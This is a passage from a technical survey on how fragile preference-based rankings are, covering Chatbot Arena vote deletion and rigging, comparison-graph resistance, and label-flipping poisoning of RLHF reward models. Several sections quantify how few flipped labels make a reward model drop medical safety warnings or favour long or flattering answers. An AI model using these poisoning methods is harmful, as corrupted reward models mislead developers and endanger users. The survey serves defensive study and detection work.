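At those rates, one model receives votes ten times as fast as the other. In a well-connected graph, a model's contribution to any resistance is roughly inversely proportional to its number of votes, so the same few false votes would move the rarely shown model about ten times as far. The rates are daily maxima, so the difference over several months is probably smaller.

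Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing, or nearly so, although the organisers' code listed only 47 as retired. They warn that the comparison graph could become disconnected. Retiring a model does not weaken the existing graph, because its old votes stay in the data and later votes never raise a resistance. But a new model can be compared only with models still in circulation, so its link to an old one runs through whichever models overlapped with both, as in tennis. Singh and colleagues simulated what could happen with a sparser graph, but they do not show that the real one had broken apart.

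The simulation had seven models with known ratings between 1000 and 1450 and a total of 2,000 comparisons. When every pair could meet, the fitted ranking matched the true order. When each model could meet only some of the others, the four weakest models were ranked in the wrong places. Three of those four were only about 50 points apart, which gives the stronger model a 57% chance of winning. Even with the votes spread evenly over all 21 pairs, the standard error of such a difference is about 20 points, so a moderately worse graph could easily put them in the wrong order. The simulation therefore combines two causes of fragility, close ratings and missing pairings. All its votes were honest, so it shows how graph structure affects chance error but does not directly test attacks.

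In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of prompts but kept the graph connected. They compared four models 1,000 times, mostly on one type of task, and then another 1,000 times, mostly on a second type. If model D left after the first phase, two of the models ranked too high and the other two too low, compared with a run in which D stayed. This happened because D's record reflected only the first mix of tasks, and no later votes corrected it. The mix also changes in practice. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Honest votes from different periods can therefore conflict in ways that an organiser might mistake for tampering.

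### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that deleting two votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. They ran the same test on three similar leaderboards for images, web development and search, and on two sports. They also studied MT-bench, a fixed set of 80 questions judged by 58 people, mostly graduate students, and separately by an AI model.

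| Data | Comparisons | Deletions that change the leader | Share of all comparisons | Deletions that change the top group, using confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA, 50 teams | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | – |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
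| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| Men's tennis, ten top players | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | – |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

The two models that swapped places at the top of Chatbot Arena were previews of GPT-4 from November 2023 and January 2024. Huang and colleagues also deleted votes at random to test the effect of accidental changes to the data. The leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials when they removed 1% of the votes, and in 97 when they removed 0.1%. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials with 1% removed.

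These figures allow a rough estimate of the lead. Deleting a random share $\alpha$ of the votes shifts an estimated score difference by about $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times its standard error, which is a tenth of a standard error for 1%. If such a shift reverses the order 23% of the time, the lead is about 0.07 standard errors. The trials with 0.1% removed give 0.06. A fresh set of 57,477 votes would therefore put the top two models in the opposite order almost half the time.

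The leaderboard also publishes rankings that allow for this uncertainty. A model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. The last column of the table gives the number of deletions needed to add a model to this top group or remove one. This number rises from 2 to 29 on Chatbot Arena and from 18 to 160 on Webdev Arena. On Search Arena it falls from 61 to 25, probably because two intervals barely overlapped or were barely separate. Shared ranks usually make the top of a list harder to change, but a few votes can still matter for any model near the threshold for overlap.

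### Separating the lead from the structure

For Bradley-Terry scores, erasing a lead of $g$ takes at least about $g/R$ deletions, where $R$ is the resistance between the two models. The standard error is about $\sqrt{R}$, so a lead of $z$ standard errors takes at least

$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{R}}$$

deletions.

Suppose each of the two GPT-4 previews had 2,000 votes, and each vote had a conductance of 0.2. In a well-connected graph, the resistance between the previews is about 1/400 + 1/400 = 0.005, so the standard error is 0.07. A lead of 0.07 standard errors is 0.005 on the log-odds scale, which gives the leader a 50.1% chance of winning a vote. The bound is one deletion, and Huang and colleagues needed two.

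Better-chosen opponents could not have protected that lead, because 0.005 is about the lowest resistance that 2,000 votes per model allow. With ten times as many votes on both models and the same lead, the minimum number of deletions would rise only to ten. Even for a lead of two standard errors, which many readers would consider solid, the minimum under these assumptions is 28 deletions, or 0.05% of all the votes, although the graph has no bottleneck.

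An experiment by Huang and colleagues separates the two causes fairly well. They removed every comparison involving one of the two GPT-4 previews, which left the leader further ahead of the runner-up. Changing the leader then took 38 deletions instead of 2, and it took 63 when they removed the models in second to fifth place. Removing comparisons can only raise resistances, apart from small changes in the fitted odds, and the removed preview had taken part in more comparisons than any other model. The graph therefore became weaker, so the larger lead must explain why changing the leader took 19 times as many deletions.

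Fragility also varies widely between positions in the same ranking. With human votes on Chatbot Arena, changing which models were in the top three took 29 deleted votes, while three were enough for the top five and one was enough for the top ten or the top twenty. No single measure of the whole graph, such as its spectral gap, can explain these differences. Both the lead and the resistance can vary from one pair of neighbours to the next, and Huang and colleagues found that pairs with smaller leads tended to flip more easily.

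In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received scores of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so neighbours in that part of the list were about 3.4 points apart on average. A gap of that size gives the higher-ranked model a 50.5% chance of winning. A developer can exploit such small differences without any false votes by testing several versions privately and publishing only the one with the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

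MT-bench is much sturdier, partly because it has only six models. Each comparison involves two of them, so an average model takes part in a third of the comparisons, or about 1,100. Chatbot Arena has at least 45 models, since one of the deleted votes involved a model ranked 45th. An average model there therefore has at most about 2,600 votes. Changing the leader takes at least 0.08% of an average model's votes on Chatbot Arena and 8% on MT-bench. The number of models thus accounts for at least a factor of seven in the difference between the shares in the table, leaving a factor of up to 100 to explain.

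Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because of its expert judges and carefully chosen questions. Their own results indicate that expert judges cannot be the whole explanation. When an AI model judged the same 80 questions, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 comparisons, or about 5% of the number involving an average model. Across the datasets that had both human and AI judges, neither gave consistently sturdier rankings. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was well ahead of the second-placed Claude-v1, although questions that separate strong models from weak ones would also widen that lead.

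MT-bench probably compares every pair of models, which complicates the comparison with Chatbot Arena. Its 2,400 AI judgments equal 80 questions times 15 pairs times two turns, which would give each pair 160 judgments. Someone who looked only at these two rankings could therefore attribute the difference between them to graph structure.

Basketball data show that a ranking can be fragile even when its comparison graph is dense. Fang and colleagues describe NBA comparison graphs as highly connected because the same teams play each other repeatedly. The 50 teams studied by Huang and colleagues played about 4,400 games each on average, and the results did not depend on anyone's judgment. Deleting 17 games still changed the top-ranked team. Huang and colleagues suggest this happened because the best teams are very close in strength. A dense graph protects a ranking from bottlenecks, but it doesn't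 widen the gap between two items that are almost equal.

Narrow leads explain little of the fragility in the GIF and YouTube data, because a false result on a clip's only link can outweigh any lead. In the tennis network, a champion from one era could be well ahead of a champion from another and still be vulnerable to changes in a small fraction of the matches. Even a well-measured item with a large lead is safe only if the links supporting that lead are strong.

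### Rigged votes on a simulated leaderboard

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds votes. They added the simulated votes to a dataset of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, published in January 2025, and did not touch the real site.

In an idealised case, the attacker cast 20,000 votes and always knew which two models had produced the answers. A chosen model climbed about four places on average when the attacker rigged only the votes involving it, and about ten when the attacker rigged every vote. These gains took 20,000 votes, equal to about 1.3% of those already in the simulated record, although Min and colleagues summarise the attack as needing only hundreds.

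Votes between two other models can help the chosen model by pushing a close rival below it. The chosen model climbed five or six places even when it appeared in none of the new comparisons. But these votes are much less effective than votes that involve the chosen model. When pairs are drawn at random from 129 models, the chosen model takes part in about 310 of 20,000 comparisons. Rigging those 310 produced four of the ten places it gained, and rigging the other 19,700 produced the remaining six. By this crude count, a vote involving the chosen model was about 40 times as effective as a vote between two others.

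This agrees with the deletion study by Huang and colleagues, in which every deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. An attacker who can choose any vote from the whole record takes the most effective ones, but an attacker who must vote on whichever pair the site presents gets few chances to cast such votes, and so also benefits from the many weaker ones. The site's choice of pairs therefore gives some protection, but not much.

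As of early 2025, according to Singh and colleagues, the leaderboard's safeguards included limits on votes per internet address, bot checks, removal of duplicate prompts and detection of malicious users. Min and colleagues simulated another defence, which discards any vote against a strong favourite. Even when it discarded every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, the attacker still gained six or seven places. Many rigged votes were between closely matched models, where either result is plausible. The same filter would have discarded the two upsets that decided first place in Huang and colleagues' data, along with many honest upsets. Adding 100,000 honest votes after the rigging reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place on average.

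### Changing the graph while the corruption stays the same

Many attack experiments cannot show how much structure matters because they use a single kind of graph. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, study an attacker who inserts false votes while the organiser is still collecting data. They argue that this is more realistic than altering recorded results, since nobody can change a finished match. The attacker targets first place under least squares or rank centrality, and chooses each false vote without knowing which honest votes will follow.

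They assume a complete comparison graph. If the votes on such a graph are evenly spread, the resistance between every pair of items is the same, so the minimum number of flipped votes under least squares depends only on the lead. A successful attack on such a graph shows that dense graphs are vulnerable too, which fits the results on leaderboards. It cannot show how many fewer flipped votes the attack would have needed across a bottleneck. The synthetic tests of Agarwal and colleagues have a similar limitation, because they vary the corruption rate but generate every graph in the same way. The simulation by Singh and colleagues varies the graph but includes no corruption.

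Yang and Ma used two designs for LMArena votes, one grouping models in threes and the other pairing them at random. The designs could be compared under the same amount of corruption, since both gave the same 30 models 110 votes each. If the random starting graph had one vote on each pair, a group of three in the grouped design had at most 30 votes against the other 27 models, while any three models in the random design had roughly 300.

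If an attacker flips ten votes in favour of one such group, spread evenly over its outside opponents, the group's least-squares score rises by twice the flipped share of its outside votes. The rise is about 0.7 in the grouped design and 0.07 in the random one, on a scale where 2 is the difference between losing and winning every vote. A rival group leading it by 0.5 would be overtaken in the grouped design but would keep most of its lead in the random one. A rival leading by 0.05 would be overtaken in both.

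## The comparison graph behind a reward model

A leaderboard compares the same few dozen models thousands of times. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, learn from a very different graph. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the usual way of building the data. A language model writes a few responses to each prompt, and people label either one pair of them or every pair. Nobody compares responses to different prompts, because it makes little sense to compare a poem with a tax calculation.

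Each node of this graph is a response to a particular prompt, so the graph has at least one separate piece per prompt. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset has 160,800 training pairs. If no prompt repeats, they form 160,800 pieces, each with two responses and one label. Every pair is then a bridge with a leverage of 1, and the ordinary spectral gap is zero. The labels determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, which is harmless if the scores are used only to compare responses to the same prompt.

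If each response had its own score, as each model on a leaderboard does, flipping one label would reverse the order of its two responses. Labelling all six pairs among four responses would lower each label's leverage to 1/2, but responses that nobody had labelled still couldn't be scored. A reward model avoids both problems by computing every score from the text with the same parameters. A label on one prompt therefore affects scores on other prompts, and labels on other prompts limit how much it can change the scores of its own pair.

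### Leverage in feature space

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) treats a reward model as a language model without its last layer, followed by a linear function. The language model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. If training changes only $\theta$, the earlier results on graphs apply exactly.

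For label $i$, let $z_i$ be the first response's features minus the second's, and let $m_i$ be +1 if the first response won and −1 if it lost. Least squares minimises the sum of $(\theta^\top z_i-m_i)^2$, which gives

$$G\theta=\sum_i m_i z_i,\qquad G=\sum_i z_i z_i^\top.$$

This is the equation $Ls=b$ with $G$ in place of the Laplacian. $G$ divided by the number of labels is the uncentered covariance matrix of the feature differences, with each pair counted once per label.

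Flipping a label in favour of the first response adds $2z$ to the right-hand side. For any two responses whose features differ by $q$, the reward gap then changes by

$$2\,q^\top G^{-1}z.$$

The label's leverage is $z^\top G^{-1}z$, which again lies between 0 and 1. If the labels span feature space, their leverages add up to $d$, by the same argument as for Foster's theorem. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, produces 4,096 features per response. With 10,000 labels and no regularization, the average leverage is 0.41, so flipping a label moves its own pair's gap by 0.82 on average. With 160,800 labels, the average leverage is 0.025.

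Ordinary comparison graphs are a special case. If the feature list has one position for every response in the dataset, with a 1 for that response and 0 everywhere else, the difference between two responses is $e_u-e_v$. $G$ is then the Laplacian of the graph of responses, which is again split into thousands of separate pieces. If the list instead has one position per language model and marks which model wrote the response, $G$ is the Laplacian of a leaderboard, a single graph that combines comparisons from all the prompts.

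The Bradley-Terry model multiplies each term in $G$ by $p(1-p)$, as it does a vote's conductance. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that when the reward is linear, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a vector that doesn't depend on the current parameters. That vector is $z$, up to sign.

### A rare kind of prompt

Suppose a reward has two features, whether a response is correct and whether it warns about a danger. Of 1,000 labels, 996 have coding prompts, and the two responses differ by 1 in correctness and contain no warnings. The other four have medical prompts, and the two responses differ only in warnings, by 1. Then $G$ has 996 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each coding label has a leverage of 1/996, and each medical label has a leverage of 1/4.

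If all four medical labels are uncorrupted and favour the warning, the weight on warnings is 1. Flipping two of them brings the weight to 0, and flipping a third makes it −0.5. By flipping 0.3% of the labels, an attacker makes the model prefer responses without warnings on every medical prompt, including prompts that nobody labelled. The 996 coding labels do not offset this, because they contain no information about warnings.

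The four medical labels together act like a bridge with four votes. Without them, the weight on warnings is undetermined, and their leverages add up to 1. Both remain true if the medical responses also differ in correctness, because the coding labels help determine only the weight on correctness.

Suppose the coding responses also differ by 0.1 in warnings, and the more correct response has the stronger warning half the time. This adds 996 × 0.01, or about 10, to the diagonal entry of $G$ for warnings, where the medical labels contribute 4.

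| How the reward model learns | Leverage of one medical label | Change in its gap after one flip | Change after flipping all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for every response | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Warnings vary only on medical prompts | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Warnings also vary slightly on coding prompts | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The last row shows that shared parameters can protect a rare kind of prompt, but only if warnings matter equally in coding and medicine. If coders honestly dislike warnings and patients need them, the coding labels will push the medical scores the wrong way even without an attacker.

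### The connectivity degree

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the spectral gap to any class of scoring functions, including neural networks. Write $\Delta f$ for the gap that a function $f$ assigns to two responses to the same prompt. Their connectivity degree is

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}[f-g]}.$$

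The infimum, or lowest achievable value, is over all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ in the class. The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree on the pairs in the training data. The denominator is the variance of $f-g$ across the test responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. If the ratio is small, two functions can agree on almost everything in the training data and still rank the test responses differently.

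When a reward model gives each of the $m$ responses to one prompt its own score and the test distribution is uniform, the connectivity degree is $m$ times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian. Each edge is weighted by the probability of comparing that pair. Equivalently, the connectivity degree is $m\lambda/N$, where $\lambda$ is the spectral gap with edges weighted by vote counts and $N$ is the total number of votes. For six responses, it is 2.4 when every pair is compared equally often and 0.375 for the two triangles joined by a bridge.

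For a linear reward, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ is $G$ divided by the number of labels. In the version that Pukdee and colleagues use for real data, $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the same matrix for the test pairs, so the result is 1 if the training and test pairs have the same distribution. If half the test prompts are medical, the example has a connectivity degree of 0.004/0.5, or 0.008, when warnings vary only on medical prompts. It rises to 0.028 when they also vary on coding prompts.

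The main theorem bounds the error in the learned reward $\hat r$ relative to the true reward $r^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta\hat r-\Delta r^*)^2\big]\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\cdot\frac1c\left(\mathfrak{R}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how well the class can fit random labels on the training pairs. The constants $c$ and $M$ depend on the range of the rewards. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof bounds the error on the compared pairs, then divides that bound by the connectivity degree to bound the error on the test pairs.

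The connectivity degree and $\mathfrak{R}$ both matter. When each prompt has one labelled pair and every response has its own score, the connectivity degree is 4 if the test uses only those responses. This is higher than for the six-item complete graph, but the bound is still useless, because separate scores can fit any labels and $\mathfrak{R}$ never shrinks. If the test includes a new response, the connectivity degree falls to zero.

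A second theorem converts the error into a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly. An error smaller than a pair's true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin, cannot reverse the pair. For any threshold $k$, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a true gap of $k$ or more, minus a term proportional to $1/(k^2\lambda_{\text{conn}})$. Larger gaps and better connectivity therefore raise the guaranteed accuracy.

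### Experiments with known rewards

To test the theory, Pukdee and colleagues created 16 items that served as both prompts and responses. They used a small neural network to generate the true rewards, then trained a network of the same shape on simulated labels.

The first experiment spaced the rewards evenly without changing their order, so that no two responses to a prompt had very close rewards. Accuracy improved, especially with few labels and on the pairs whose rewards had been closest.

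Next, they kept the rewards fixed and changed how they drew the rejected responses. Drawing them almost uniformly gave a connectivity degree of 3 to 4. Drawing almost only very bad responses lowered it to 0.03, and almost only very good ones to 0.006. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. We would expect this of a worst-case measure, since the functions that the data cannot distinguish may be unrelated to the true reward.

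They also chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity, but this improved accuracy only when the true gaps were large.

In the experiment closest to corruption, Pukdee and colleagues altered the win probabilities around triangles of responses. They raised each response's chance against one rival and lowered it against another, keeping its expected total of wins the same. In terms of the Hodge decomposition, they added pure curl. With 131,072 labels, this inconsistency left the learned rewards about as close to the original ones, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.10 without the change. But it made the predicted win probabilities less accurate, raising their average error from 2.8 to 6.6 percentage points.

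### Four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then trained linear reward models on fixed Llama-3.1-8B features, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. All four shared one test set of UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Connectivity degree (× 10⁻⁴) | Average gap in learned reward (margin) | Accuracy |
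|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.77 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.53 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.83 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.26 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but is more accurate than both safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but larger gaps, and it is the most accurate. The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish it, especially since they also differ in subject and labellers. PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but is slightly more accurate.

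The absolute values are also hard to interpret. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set is 0.0009, although the definition gives 1 for identical distributions. The difference probably comes from estimating 4,096 directions from a limited number of pairs, which makes the smallest eigenvalue very sensitive to chance.

### From honest errors to false labels

All of these results concern sampling error. The theorems assume that labels come from the true win probabilities, and the experiments used no falsified labels. Part of the theory still applies to false labels if the reward is linear and training minimises squared error.

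Suppose an attacker flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. Each flip changes one outcome by 2, so the mean squared change in the outcomes is $4\varepsilon$. Least squares projects the outcomes onto what the features can fit, and a projection cannot make a change larger. The mean squared change in the reward gaps on the training pairs is therefore at most $4\varepsilon$. By the definition of connectivity, using the version for real data, the root-mean-square change on the test pairs is at most

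$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}}.$$

In the medical example, flipping all four labels gives $\varepsilon=0.004$, and the connectivity degree is 0.008, so the bound is 1.41. The actual root-mean-square change in the gap is also 1.41, since the gap changes by 2 on the medical half of the test pairs and by 0 on the rest. As with votes on a graph, collecting more labels in the same proportions does not lower this bound. For Bradley-Terry rewards, a similar argument gives a bound of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\lambda_{\text{conn}}}$ divided by the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ on the training pairs.

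With the connectivity measured for UltraFeedback, flipping 1% of the labels gives a bound of 6.7, which is useless because the difference between certain defeat and certain victory is only 2. The bound also describes an average, so it can be small even when the attacker has reversed every medical preference. If only 0.4% of test prompts are medical, as in training, the connectivity degree is 1 and the bound is 0.13.

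Regularization, a penalty on large weights, reduces the leverage of every label, but its protection is limited because it also shrinks the gap produced by honest labels. In the medical example, adding a penalty of 4 to the diagonal of $G$ halves both the effect of a flipped medical label, from 0.5 to 0.25, and the gap, from 1 to 0.5, so two flips still produce a tie. Stopping training early has a similar effect, since gradient descent is slow to learn a weight that only four labels in a thousand affect.

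Fine-tuning usually changes the features as well as the last layer, so $z$ becomes the gradient of the reward gap with respect to all the parameters and changes during training. A false label can therefore alter what the network treats as similar, an effect that no fixed matrix $G$ captures. High connectivity estimated with linear rewards also does not guarantee high connectivity for a larger network because, as Pukdee and colleagues point out, a richer class of functions can only have a lower connectivity degree.

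### What makes a label influential

In the linear case, deleting a label changes the test loss by approximately

$$(1-p)\;v^\top H^{-1}z,$$

where $1-p$ is the label's surprise, as for a deleted vote, $v$ is the gradient of the test loss, and $H$ is $G$ with the Bradley-Terry weights. A surprising label has the largest effect if the test pairs depend on a direction that few other labels cover. Researchers apply the same formula, called an influence function, to neural networks, with gradients in place of feature differences.

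Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used these functions to look for false labels in the training data of a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, or 4.2% to favour flattering ones. They ranked each label by its estimated harm to performance on a small trusted set. The chance that a flipped label ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods.

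The trusted set was designed to reveal the particular bias. For length, it contained only pairs in which the better response was also short. With a trusted set from another dataset, the figure fell to 0.62. An organiser who does not know the attacker's goal would find it harder to build such a set. The method also found errors in the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels it rated most harmful for length to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

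The matrix $H$ matters for finding harmful labels. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) compared the full formula with a version that leaves out $H$, and so ignores how well other labels cover a direction. On about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, the simplified version was no better than chance at finding harmful labels, but it was better than the full formula at finding helpful ones. Removing the 10% of labels that the full formula rated most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, but that is about one standard error for a test of 1,000 pairs, so the gain could be chance.

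The same label can help one model and harm another, depending on what each has already learned, so its effect cannot be predicted from a graph of which responses people compared. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, studied direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They sorted 5,000 pairs by estimated benefit and continued training on each third separately. The lowest third made the model worse on held-out pairs. The highest third helped at first, but then the model overfitted. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement.

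In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the combined effect of many false labels by swapping random labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models on networks of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16% false labels for the smaller network and 33% for the larger. In a linear model, flipping a random share $s$ of labels multiplies every expected gap by $1-2s$, so the gap halves at 25%. This factor does not change the order of any two responses, which helps explain why swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller network's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

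Wu also chose which 30% of the labels to swap by the size of the reward gap. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both networks, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The linear model predicts the opposite, because a flipped label removes evidence in proportion to the gap between its responses, so leverage in a fixed feature space does not explain this result. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs.

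In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for every training pair instead of scoring labels one at a time. They do this by differentiating the loss on a trusted target set through long stretches of training. The method works much worse when it differentiates through only one or a few training steps, which suggests that the course of training matters as well as the data.

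Driss and colleagues trained on 155,577 human preferences from the Arena leaderboard and used science, mathematics and coding pairs as the target. Weighting the training examples lowered the loss on held-out pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. Always predicting even odds would give a loss of 0.693. Selecting pairs by estimated influence gave smaller gains, and when they kept only a small share of the data, this method tended to select long responses. When they mixed in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries, optimization lowered the weights on those examples, and performance almost always recovered.

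This defence depends on a target set that covers the prompts under attack. If the medical prompts in the earlier example received ten times the weight because users needed better medical answers, but the target set was too small to reveal false labels, the extra weight would help the attacker. In the version where warnings also vary on coding prompts, flipping all four medical labels would move the medical gaps by 1.6 instead of 0.57.

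## Choosing which responses to compare when some labels may be corrupted

The organiser of a preference dataset decides how many responses to generate for each prompt, which pairs to label, and which rater labels each pair. Suppose every prompt has four responses, A to D from best to worst, and the organiser can afford 600 labels. In the table below, each response has its own score, each label counts as +1 or −1, and the scores are fitted by least squares.

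| Design | Pairs per prompt | Prompts covered | Independent cycles | Smallest cut | Change in a pair's gap after one false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 600 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best against each of the others (a star) | 3 | 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best against a random other | 1 | 600 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best against worst | 1 | 600 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All pairs | 6 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The cuts count only responses that appear in at least one label. Labelling all pairs is the only design in which a false label can contradict other labels on the same prompt, but it covers a sixth as many prompts as the single-pair designs. That is a drawback because labels on other prompts also limit the effect of a false label.

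Even when every pair is labelled, the order of two responses next to each other in the ranking depends on one label. If four responses are ranked A, B, C, D, then A and B both beat C and D, so only the A–B label separates them, and flipping it swaps them. The extra pairs protect the order of responses that are further apart. Putting D above A takes three false labels, compared with one if A–D is the only pair labelled.

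The star and the two designs that pair the best response with one other all require a rater to pick the best response first. If a careless rater picks B, the second-best, the star contains one false label (B over A) and two true ones. Pairing B with a random other response gives a false label a third of the time. Pairing it with the worst gives a true label, so best against worst tolerates small mistakes. A dishonest rater would pick D, the worst, which makes all three of the star's labels false. A dishonest rater can also reverse the one label in best against worst as easily as any other.

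### Six labels from one rater

The table assumes that the labels on a prompt are independent, but often they are not. To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked each labeler to rank between four and nine responses, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

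Suppose one rater ranks the four responses in reverse, as D, C, B, A, so that all six pairwise labels are false. Least squares gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 from an honest ranking, and the same scores with opposite signs from the reversed one. The reversal changes the gap between A and D by 3, whereas a rater who labelled only A–D could change it by 2.

Consistency checks can't detect a dishonest ranking from a single rater, because any ranking, honest or not, is free of circular triples. Least squares leaves some error, since labels of ±1 can't express that A is further ahead of D than of B, but that error is one-sixth of the total sum of squares for all 24 possible orders. The graph has three independent cycles and a smallest cut of three edges, but one person supplied every label. Labelling more pairs gives no protection if the same rater labels them all.

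Six independent labels, by contrast, would have 64 possible outcomes, and the 40 that are not rankings all contain a circular triple. If an attacker flips one label in an honest set, the flip creates a circular triple in three of the six cases and only swaps two neighbouring responses in the other three.

An organiser can get most of this benefit without buying more labels by splitting the six pairs among three raters:

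- one labels A–B and C–D
- one labels A–C and B–D
- one labels A–D and B–C

Each rater now controls only one of any response's three labels. If one rater flips both of their labels, A's lead over D shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, but A stays ahead. Any two raters who collude can still put D above A. This design takes more reading time, since three people rather than one must read all four responses.

Having different raters label the same pair also helps protect against corrupted labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers supplied four annotations for each item. It has 10,461 distinct responses to 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt, so the graph within a prompt is usually a single pair. That pair is a bridge, but one dishonest rater has only a quarter of the votes on it, and it takes two to turn an otherwise unanimous result into a tie.

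The way an organiser converts a ranking into pairs does little to limit the damage from a dishonest rater. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for role-play, uses three conversions: pairing only neighbours in the ranking, which gives a chain; pairing the best and the worst with every other response; and using all pairs. For four responses these give three, five and six pairs, and reversing the ranking makes them all false. The conversion matters more for honest mistakes. If a rater accidentally swaps two neighbours, one label in three is false in the chain, compared with one in six with all pairs.

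Rankings can also give one rater too much weight in training. When InstructGPT's developers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated, so they instead trained on all of a prompt's pairs as a single batch element. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), averaging the loss over a prompt's pairs also stops prompts with more responses from dominating. Averaging should limit a dishonest rater's influence for the same reason, since without it someone who ranks nine responses contributes 36 terms to the loss, six times as many as someone who ranks four.

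### Best-of-N data

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt and pairs the best one with a rejected response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what a reward model learns from such pairs and how that depends on N.

Their simplest case draws the rejected response independently from the same language model. Let F be the share of the model's responses that are no better than a given response. If individual responses are rare, the best of N is that response about $NF^{N-1}$ times as often as a single draw is. Bradley-Terry training recovers the logarithm of this ratio, so the learned scores keep the true order, and the gap between two responses is about

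$$(N-1)\log\frac{F}{F'}.$$

With N = 2, the gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59, so the better response wins 64% of the time. With N = 8, the gap is 4.1 and the better response wins 98% of the time. The wider gaps at larger N make the order easier to learn from few labels.

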